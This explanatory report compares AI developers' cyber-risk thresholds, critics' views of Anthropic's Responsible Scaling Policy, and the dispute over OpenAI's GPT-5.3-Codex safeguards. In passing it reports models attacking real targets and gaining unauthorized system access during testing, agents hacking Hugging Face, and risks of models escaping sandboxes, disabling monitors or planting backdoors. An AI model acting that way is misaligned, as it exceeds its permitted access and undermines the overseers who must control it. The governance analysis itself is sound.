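# How outside critics have rated AI developers' frameworks on cyber risk

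## What a cyber threshold is and which frameworks have one

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and managing the severe risks those models could bring. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others have since written their own. Some frameworks set a cyber threshold, the level of hacking capability at which stronger protections become compulsory. Others name cyberattacks as a danger but set no threshold. Researchers, watchdog groups and governments have all assessed how the frameworks handle cyber risk.

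Attackers already use AI models in serious cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes two cases that Anthropic uncovered. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations within a month. The agent scanned for weak entry points, stole passwords, wrote malware and drafted ransom demands of up to $500,000. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI agents carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

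Defenders can use the same skill, which makes it awkward to regulate. OpenAI released its specialist model GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers in November 2026. It said at the time that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI also sent 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed fixes.

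### The if-then promise

The core of a safety framework is a promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will put certain safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk, such as blocking dangerous requests, limiting who can use the model, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without restrictions).

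Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, gives unusually clear definitions of a threshold and the protections it triggers. A "Capability Threshold" is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing protections would leave a meaningfully higher risk, so the developer must upgrade them. The "Required Safeguards" are the standard the upgraded protections must meet.

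For example, one threshold covered weapons of mass destruction. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, it required protections called ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level). These were designed to withstand misuse and theft of the weights by attackers other than states.

Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested in full. It counted a model as notably more capable after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of training scale that accounts for better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Such a model then went through full testing. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, moving to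 ASL-3 and testing again to confirm that the next level of safeguards was unnecessary.

A cyber threshold is a level of skill at attacking computer systems that triggers a developer's commitments when a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

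### Testing for a capability and acting on the result

A developer can carefully test a model's hacking ability and publish the scores without committing to act on them. In version 2.2 of the RSP, for example, Anthropic placed "Cyber Operations" outside its table of thresholds, in a separate list of capabilities that needed more investigation. It promised to consult experts, run tests before or after deployment, and document any salient results, but it promised only to consider tiered access or phased releases. Anthropic wrote that it was "not clear at present" what level would trigger stronger safeguards or what those safeguards would be, partly because the same capabilities might prove useful for defence.

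So the procedure included testing for cyber but set no fixed consequence for a worrying result, and later versions of the RSP do not add one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) says that after version 3.0, evaluation continues with no policy commitment to trigger safeguards.

With a threshold, a test result can change a developer's obligations under its own policy, as happened with OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra; it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. After further evaluations it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, ties that designation to stronger safeguards. One can doubt whether the safeguards were good enough, but there was a published rule to judge them by.

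OpenAI wrote the rule and decides when it has minimized a risk "sufficiently", on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of its own leaders. A threshold also doesn't show how safely a company behaves. A developer without one may still block cyber requests, screen customers and guard its weights, but it has not committed in advance to when it must do so.

### What developers promised at Seoul

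The closest thing to a common standard is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers signed at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Each signatory agreed to set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Anterola and colleagues write that all the frontier AI companies have adopted the commitments.

That undertaking concerns risk, while most frameworks set their thresholds by capability. Risk also depends on who can use the model. A model with strong hacking skills poses little risk if nobody can reach it, and a mediocre one can do a lot of damage if thousands of criminals use it. A capability threshold is therefore a stand-in for the risk threshold the signatories promised to define. It is convenient because a developer can test a model far more easily than it can forecast harm.

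The undertaking also does not list risk domains. It does not specify whether cyber risk counts as "severe", so it is unclear whether a developer with thresholds for biological weapons but none for cyberattacks has fallen short of it.

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published safety policies. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found that nine of them included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. These figures cover thresholds in any domain, not just cyber. Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no authoritative, universally accepted set of cyber thresholds, so each company has written its own.

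### The cyber provisions, developer by developer

Thresholds come in two broad types. A capability-based threshold is defined by what the model can do, such as finding unknown flaws or running an intrusion from start to finish. An outcome-based threshold is defined by the harm the model could cause. For example, a model that can break into well-defended networks has crossed a capability-based threshold even if only a few vetted security firms may use it. It may not have crossed an outcome-based one, because the likely harm depends on who has access.

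A few terms recur in the thresholds. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened target is a system with serious defences. Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than without it. Expected harm is the number of attacks times the chance that each succeeds times the damage per success.

Developers revise these documents often, so dates matter. OpenAI's two levels come from the second version of its framework, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI was still assigning "Critical" ratings in November. Google DeepMind's wording dates from September 2025, and Anterola and colleagues were still using it for their comparison in July 2026. Anthropic's latest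 text is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Jackson and colleagues recorded the remaining provisions in January 2026, and any of those developers may have changed theirs since.

| Developer | Framework and date | Cyber provision, in brief | Type | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework v2, April 2025: High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Capability-based | CNA, November 2026 |
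| OpenAI | Same document: Critical | With tools, the model finds and builds working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Capability-based | CNA, November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Cyber uplift level 1: enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Outcome-based | Anterola and colleagues, July 2026 |
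| Anthropic (former) | RSP 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to February 2026 | "Cyber Operations" named for ongoing assessment; threshold and safeguards undecided | None set | Anthropic, May 2025 |
| Anthropic (current) | RSP 3.0 to 3.4, from February 2026 | No cyber row | None set | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Three outcomes: automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network; automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud | Outcome-based | Jackson and colleagues, January 2026 |
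| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, 2025 | Critical: material uplift, beyond public tools, that lets a moderately skilled actor discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Capability-based | Jackson and colleagues, January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, 2025 | High: meaningful uplift to low- or medium-skilled actors in highly disruptive attacks. Critical: the same for low-skilled actors exploiting major vulnerabilities, or novel strategies against hardened targets for expert actors | Capability-based | Jackson and colleagues, January 2026 |
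| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, 2025 | The model automates powerful offensive operations in a way that could cause critical damage | Capability-based, with a damage condition | Jackson and colleagues, January 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy 1.0, 2024 | Critical: the model is effective at real-world offence; for instance, it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days at least tenfold | Capability-based | Jackson and colleagues, January 2026 |
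| xAI | Framework of 2025 | A "basic refusal policy" for cyber misuse; further thresholds planned | None set | Jackson and colleagues, January 2026 |
| Nvidia, Cohere, Naver | Frameworks of 2025 | Cyber risk acknowledged, no threshold specified | None set | Jackson and colleagues, January 2026 |

Seven of these twelve developers have a cyber threshold. Of the five companies that get most of the outside attention, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have one, while Anthropic and (as of January 2026) xAI do not.

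Some of the labels are open to dispute. Jackson and colleagues group Google DeepMind with the developers that use capability thresholds and treat Meta as the exception, but Anterola and colleagues class Google's threshold as outcome-based. The second reading fits the text better, because additional expected harm triggers the threshold. Meta calls its thresholds "outcomes", but the first two, breaking into a protected network and exploiting zero-days at speed, are tasks a model performs, and only the fraud outcome is plainly a harm. Meta does attach a threat scenario to each outcome, with conditions on cost or time. The network scenario, for example, requires that the model break in for significantly less than black-market services charge, or in a short time. Alongside this scenario, Meta lists the enabling capability of solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level.

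Jackson and colleagues include wording from RSP 2.2, a former version of Anthropic's framework, in their table of industry thresholds, next to OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic had explicitly declined to make this description a threshold, though it reads like one because it mentions zero-day exploit chains and hard-to-detect intrusions.

The current RSP has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel types. Another covers misaligned AI systems (systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the last covers AI that automates the work of top research teams. The policy also calls for strong security around model weights, which protects the model from attackers but does not limit its use in attacks.

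For each threshold, Anthropic now also separates what it plans to do as a company from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. A cyber threshold added today would therefore not automatically be as binding as the thresholds in version 2.2. Anthropic must also publish regular Risk Reports that cover at least the threats behind the four thresholds, but including cyber is optional. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists recent revisions to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, but no new cyber threshold.

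Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second framework that covers cyber risk, which complicates any claim that a company "has no cyber threshold". OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, although OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework also sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into risk tiers, but does not explicitly link them to thresholds. Anthropic's RSP, the policy that sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk, has no cyber threshold.

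## Criticism of Anthropic for having no cyber threshold

Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, had no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but its general wording covered them. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse of any kind. Early critics complained that this category was too broad.

In *Responsible Scaling* (March 2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's policy with the British government's guidance on scaling AI responsibly. They judged Anthropic's breakdown of risks "too high-level" and asked Anthropic and other companies to set thresholds for narrower types of risk, such as by separating biological misuse from cyber misuse.

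The researchers wanted each threshold stated as a yearly probability. Other industries already limit the probability of accidents that kill many people. For events with at least 1,000 deaths, these limits range from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. The researchers tentatively suggested that a developer choose a figure in that range for ASL-4 and set the ASL-3 figure a hundred times lower. If the ASL-4 figure were one in 10,000, a model would reach ASL-3 once it raised the yearly probability of such an event by one in a million, before counting any safeguards.

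This would be awkward to apply to cyber risk because a developer would have to estimate how often hackers using the model would kill a thousand people, and most cybercrime causes financial losses rather than deaths. A company could still accept the case for a separate cyber threshold and measure the harm another way.

The 2023 policy supports the complaint about breadth, although Anthropic was already doing part of what the researchers wanted. It had promised to develop evaluations for cyber threats. According to the model card for Claude 3, the technical report released with that model, Anthropic tested cyber skills separately and set an ASL-3 boundary for them. Anderson-Samways and colleagues objected that Anthropic had not tied such boundaries to any level of harm. They cited the boundary for autonomous replication, which a model crossed by passing half of a set of tasks at least one time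 in ten. It is hard to say how dangerous a model with that score would be.

RSP 2.0, released in October 2024, divided misuse by type but weakened the policy's treatment of cyber risk. It gave chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons their own threshold, but only listed cyber for further investigation. On paper, a model that greatly increased the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks would have reached ASL-3 under the first policy's general wording, whereas RSP 2.0 set no fixed consequence for such a model.

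In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, reported the lack of a cyber threshold more than he criticized it. He noted that, under the new wording, Anthropic thought cyber capabilities required "significant investigation", then objected that the policy had almost nothing on models that scheme or copy themselves out of the company's control. Anthropic staff who answered him online discussed how thoroughly the company had tested earlier models and who might audit it.

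### Cyber disappears from the policy

RSP 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed cyber from the list of capabilities to investigate. Two reviews picked this up.

Williams and Freund were fairly positive about the new policy overall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post giving their own views on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research centre. But they reported that Anthropic had removed its references to cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear risks, without explaining why in the policy. They suggested that Anthropic might now think these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

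They add in a footnote that cyber had never been a formal category in the old RSP, only a capability under "active assessment". So Anthropic had no cyber threshold to drop in February 2026. It dropped a modest promise to keep studying cyber capabilities, which was the policy's only promise about cyber.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that cyber operations were "fully gone" from Anthropic's policy, although both OpenAI and Google treat them as a core test. He wondered whether Anthropic had removed the category because its models would now pass every test. He asked the company to explain either why cyber risk was not relevant or why its new threshold for sabotage by AI models covered it well enough. He also proposed that every Risk Report include a section called "Risks Not Considered", explaining why it omitted any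 risk that another major developer tracks. He thought a sentence or two would be enough for some risks.

The policy text and the comparison with OpenAI and Google both support him. But his claim that Anthropic has "eliminated" cybersecurity as a threat type goes too far if he means the company stopped working on it, because Anthropic kept testing its models' hacking skills and limiting their use.

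Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, partly answers his question about sabotage. It describes how a model used inside a powerful organization might insert and exploit security flaws, and it lists backdoors in code and a model's escape from the company's control among the ways sabotage could happen. All of these involve a model acting on its own. The sabotage threshold does not apply when a criminal directs Claude to break into a hospital's network, because the model is doing what its user asked.

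Anthropic's threshold for automated research could also cover cyber misuse. At that level, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, has become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which would include a catastrophic cyberattack. But a model reaches the threshold only when it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when AI research by AI dramatically accelerates progress. It could become very capable at hacking well before then. The argument about users is also an industry-wide recommendation, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

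### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

When it announced RSP 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for restructuring the policy: its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The announcement did not mention dropping cyber from the policy.

The difficulty of testing cannot fully explain why Anthropic has no cyber threshold, because Anthropic's own example of that difficulty is biology, where it kept its thresholds. Its models pass most of the quick biological tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but they are not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies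 finished. Hacking is also quicker to test than biological risk, since a model can attempt a complete attack on a simulated network without laboratory work.

Neither the announcement of version 3.0 nor the changelog gives a reason for omitting cyber. In the changelog, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. The entries for the four later versions deal with automated research, novel weapons, outside review and who may read the Risk Reports.

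Anthropic comes closest to explaining the lack of a cyber threshold in the RSP's definition of "catastrophic risk". It defines the term as the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic wants the RSP to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and leaves other risks to separate compliance documents and its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do. The February Risk Report illustrates the scale, giving priority to forms of sabotage that could greatly raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more.

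Most cybercrime falls far short of destabilizing global systems, even when it does terrible harm, as when a gang uses Claude to extort hospitals. But an attack that shut down power grids or payment systems in several countries at once might well count. To exclude cyber risk on grounds of scale, Anthropic would need to argue that such an attack is too unlikely even with the help of its best models, or that other measures make it so.

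Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic has no cyber threshold because the risk is not large enough. Mowshowitz, reviewing the second Risk Report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), wrote that he understood the case that cyber was not catastrophic enough on its own, but still found it "odd, even now" to exclude it. This argument fits the policy's definition and is probably part of the explanation, but it remains the reviewers' inference, since neither review quotes Anthropic making it.

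### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and has no chapter on cyber. The security blog ai.rud.is pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that cyber also had no formal rating, even though it was "the single heaviest driver of change in the whole document".

The blog's main example is Anthropic's rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which rose from "very low" to "low". The UK AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, with internet access and its safeguards off, and the model attacked real targets. The blog, ai.rud.is, calls this the "single heaviest driver" of the higher rating. That is the blogger's judgement, not Anthropic's finding. Anthropic's own explanation, which Mowshowitz quotes, is broader. The company thought its arguments still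 supported "very low" but chose "low" because of "increased uncertainty". The two accounts are compatible, since a surprising incident makes a company less sure of its models.

This episode is also weaker evidence for a missing threshold than it looks. Mythos 5 took those actions without anyone telling it to attack outsiders, so the misalignment chapter was a reasonable place to discuss them, and the RSP does have a threshold for misalignment. But the report has no comparable place to assess what criminals or spies could do with Mythos 5 if they got hold of it.

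Other parts of the report deal with human attackers, but only piecemeal. One part covers distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one to copy its abilities. An attacker who copied Claude's hacking skills this way would have them without Anthropic's restrictions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copy improves on tests of coding, cyber offence or biology, which Anthropic considers high-risk.

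As a defence, Anthropic hides some of the original model's reasoning. It shows users summaries of the model's thinking, and a smaller model rewrites the text between its actions. When Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts, those models improved clearly less on the coding and cyber tests than they would have otherwise, while the biology results were mixed. At the report's cut-off date, only one model, Fable 5, had these defences, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

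Anthropic also plans to keep customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models. A hacking campaign can consist of many requests that each look harmless, so the company has to compare requests over time to recognize it. Anthropic reports catching several attacks in which someone used a customer's stolen account or access key against that customer. Some customers now have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, and they would lose that privacy.

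Anthropic plainly takes cyber misuse seriously, and the critics do not show otherwise. For each of the RSP's priority risks, a Risk Report brings together the threat, the models' abilities, the safeguards and an overall rating, covering both the risk Anthropic adds and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. For cyber, readers have to collect this information from the chapters and appendices, and there is no overall rating.

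### Restricting cyber use without a threshold

Anthropic's best defence is that it has acted on cyber risk without having a threshold. According to ai.rud.is, tests before the release of Mythos 5 showed a significant jump in offensive cyber capability. Anthropic published the evidence and did not put the model on general release. It started Project Glasswing, a programme in which invited organizations use the model to secure critical software. It has since announced an expansion to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

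Anthropic gave defenders the full model, Mythos 5, and gave the public a restricted version, Fable 5. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has classifiers (separate programs that check requests and responses) that block a wider range of dangerous material. Restricting access in this way is roughly the purpose of a cyber threshold, and Anthropic did it without having one in its policy.

Anthropic also acts against customers who misuse its models. It analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations, including cyber operations, that it disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model.

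That last finding is encouraging but hard to interpret. The restrictions may have kept attackers away from the strongest models, but few people have access to Mythos 5, Fable 5 is newer than the other models, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. Bans also have a more basic limit, because they usually come after someone has started using the model for an attack.

Mowshowitz is critical of the policy, but in his review of the August report he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made what seemed like good choices about which models to release and when. He also expected a developer to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically had not. If he is right about that, the lack of a cyber threshold matters less than it first appears.

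Access limits can fail. In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several models by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform, which a cyber threshold would not have fixed. One of the models was Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, which remained accessible for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody obtained model weights or customer data.

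The same blogger thinks the restrictions achieve little because equally capable models, such as GLM 5.3, are freely available. The blogger presents this as opinion and gives no test results. If true, this would weaken the case for a threshold as much as the case for Anthropic's existing limits, since neither affects a model that anyone can download.

### What a threshold would add

A cyber threshold would make it harder for Anthropic to withdraw its present safeguards. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, vetting of exempt users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security for the weights. Because these protections are already in place, the threshold now serves mainly to set a minimum that Anthropic has said it will not go below, rather than to warn that protections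 are needed. A cyber threshold could do the same even if, as Mowshowitz suspects, the models would already pass every test.

The RSP contains no such minimum for cyber. Anthropic could invite many more organizations to use Mythos 5, or block fewer cyber requests on Fable 5, without changing the policy. To weaken the biological promise openly, however, it would have to revise the RSP. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would propose the change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic would then publish the new text with a record of the differences. This process would not stop a determined company, but outsiders would at least know about the change.

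Anthropic would also have to decide how well to protect a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack. Its current security standard is based on other threats. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard in May 2025, it argued that its threat model for weapons of mass destruction involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from someone finding a way around the safeguards than from theft. On this argument, a few employees capable of stealing the weights made little difference to the risk.

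That reasoning may not carry over to cyber. A single state intelligence service with a stolen copy of Mythos 5 could do a great deal of damage, and it would not have to get past any classifiers. Yet the ASL-3 standard does not cover states that use novel attacks to steal a model, and ai.rud.is reports Anthropic's view that no leading developer can currently stop them. A cyber threshold would not enable Anthropic to stop them either, but it would oblige the company to explain why its present security was acceptable for such a model, or to say openly that it was not.

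Thresholds can also cover what a developer does before release, when restrictions on customers do not help. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, and that an outside company's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access. Mowshowitz notes that models had this unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. A rule like OpenAI's for development at the Critical level could have set conditions for running such tests.

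There is good reason to doubt that a cyber threshold would have been enough. OpenAI had cyber thresholds when its own agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule about safeguards helps only if the developer has correctly judged the model's abilities and set up the test properly.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better and costs no more to put in place. Williams and Freund single this out as a valuable addition. But the promise covers only "our prioritized risks", which do not appear to include cyber. If OpenAI or Google found a much better way to stop hackers from misusing a model, this clause would not oblige Anthropic to try to match it.

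A threshold in a voluntary policy, however, binds a developer only as long as the developer chooses to keep it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on RSP 3.0, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though people easily got the impression that it was binding. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold, or find some way to ignore it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should honour it even then, because otherwise the commitment means little.

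A threshold can also discourage honesty. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the old RSP gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because that would have required very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. A strict cyber threshold could create the same incentive, perhaps a stronger one, since the safeguards could also take a useful tool away from defenders. A minimum based on what Anthropic already does would avoid most of this problem, because declaring that a model had reached it would require little new from the company.

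Anthropic's experience with biology shows the limits of a threshold. From May 2025 to April 2026, despite the ASL-3 protections, the outside workers who rate its models' answers used the models with no classifiers blocking dangerous biology. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 workers had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later checked the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

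So the threshold did not prevent an eleven-month failure. But Anthropic must rate the risk from biological weapons in its Risk Reports, and it disclosed the failure and raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. If its cyber classifiers failed in the same way, the RSP would not require Anthropic to report the failure, and Anthropic could not raise its cyber rating because it does not have one.

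## Complaints about how OpenAI and Google apply their cyber thresholds

Outsiders have questioned whether OpenAI and Google apply their cyber thresholds properly. A developer can misjudge whether a model has reached a threshold, or leave out a safeguard it promised for models that reach it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. Within a week the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a proven breach could cost OpenAI millions of dollars.

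OpenAI trained Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of its riskier cyber functions to verify their identity. The complaint was not about criminals using the model. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026) even called it "weird" that OpenAI restricted Codex more than Anthropic restricted its own coding tool, Claude Code.

The Midas Project was worried that a misaligned model with strong hacking skills might break out of the closed environment it runs in or disable the software that monitors it. Because of this risk, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" whenever it deploys models at its High threshold internally on a large scale.

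The Midas Project read this requirement literally. It argued that OpenAI needed the safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex was at the High level, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

OpenAI bases its reading on the next column of the same table, which describes the risk. OpenAI warns there that a model could get around its technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argues that the safeguards are necessary only when a model has both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

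OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, gives this interpretation in a note. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in future versions. It later told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

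OpenAI's reading has some basis. The safeguards are meant to address the risk described beside them, and a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape. The Preparedness Framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm.

But OpenAI is supposed to make such arguments in a Safeguards Report, which its Safety Advisory Group then reviews. In its table of less developed risks, under long-range autonomy, OpenAI says that a model at High in any main category will require a safeguards report on misalignment. OpenAI lists this in a column headed "potential response", which makes the promise weaker. Still, the natural reading is that OpenAI should have argued in a report that the model lacked autonomy, rather than use the lack of autonomy as a reason not to need one.

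OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, and it saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop a harmful action as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

The evidence that the model lacked autonomy was also weak. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench and on its experts' judgement. OpenAI's own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the realistic multi-stage attacks that the security firm Irregular gave it.

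OpenAI was more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High threshold for cyber capability, but treated the model as High because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

OpenAI's position is hard to justify because cyber capability and long-range autonomy overlap. A model can reach the High cyber threshold by being able to automate whole cyber operations, and the framework defines long-range autonomy as carrying out enough steps to complete something like a serious cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model could automate such operations, so it had little basis for being confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

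Outsiders had noticed the unclear wording long before the dispute. In April 2025, Stein-Perlman interpreted the rule in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* much as the Midas Project later did, but qualified his reading with "probably". Three months later, in *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), he called the triggers for the misalignment safeguards "ambiguous" and complained that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy.

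So Calvin was probably too quick to call the rule clear. But the Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, and the timeline supports this. OpenAI had ten months to fix the wording, but it announced its narrower reading on the same day it released the first model to which the rule might apply.

### Test results without a pass mark

A developer can also avoid its obligations by concluding, on poor evidence, that a model is below the threshold. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers published test scores without explaining why those scores meant their models were safe.

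Stein-Perlman's OpenAI example involved capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had said its models were not dangerous at hacking partly because they did not "sufficiently succeed" at the professional-level challenges. But according to Stein-Perlman, deep research, a model that browses the web to write reports, solved 70% of them without using the internet. OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient.

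In the system card for deep research, OpenAI rated the model Medium for cybersecurity, a level it has since abolished. It said none of the models it tested reached High "even under our most generous estimate". That estimate counted attempts in which a model might have found help with the challenges online. This was a sensible precaution against underrating the model, but readers still could not tell how far a score of 70% was from High.

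OpenAI gave a better explanation with GPT-5.3-Codex, eight months after Stein-Perlman's post. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. OpenAI now tested for each skill, and a model had to do well on all three tests before OpenAI would consider it High, though even that did not prove the model was High.

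A score of 70% on the professional challenges might not have been alarming, partly because capture-the-flag challenges follow a planned route and test skills in isolation. A model can do well on them and still be unable to run a real campaign.

But OpenAI still did not state the pass marks in its text. It had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, too inconsistent for High. It tested consistency with CVE-Bench, in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran only 34 of the challenges, so the difference is about one challenge.

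The difference was much bigger in the simulated networks, where the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one eight. That may well have decided the matter. OpenAI's leaders also considered other evidence, and a rigid pass mark would be a poor substitute for judgement. But without published pass marks, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI moved them or how close the next model is to reaching them.

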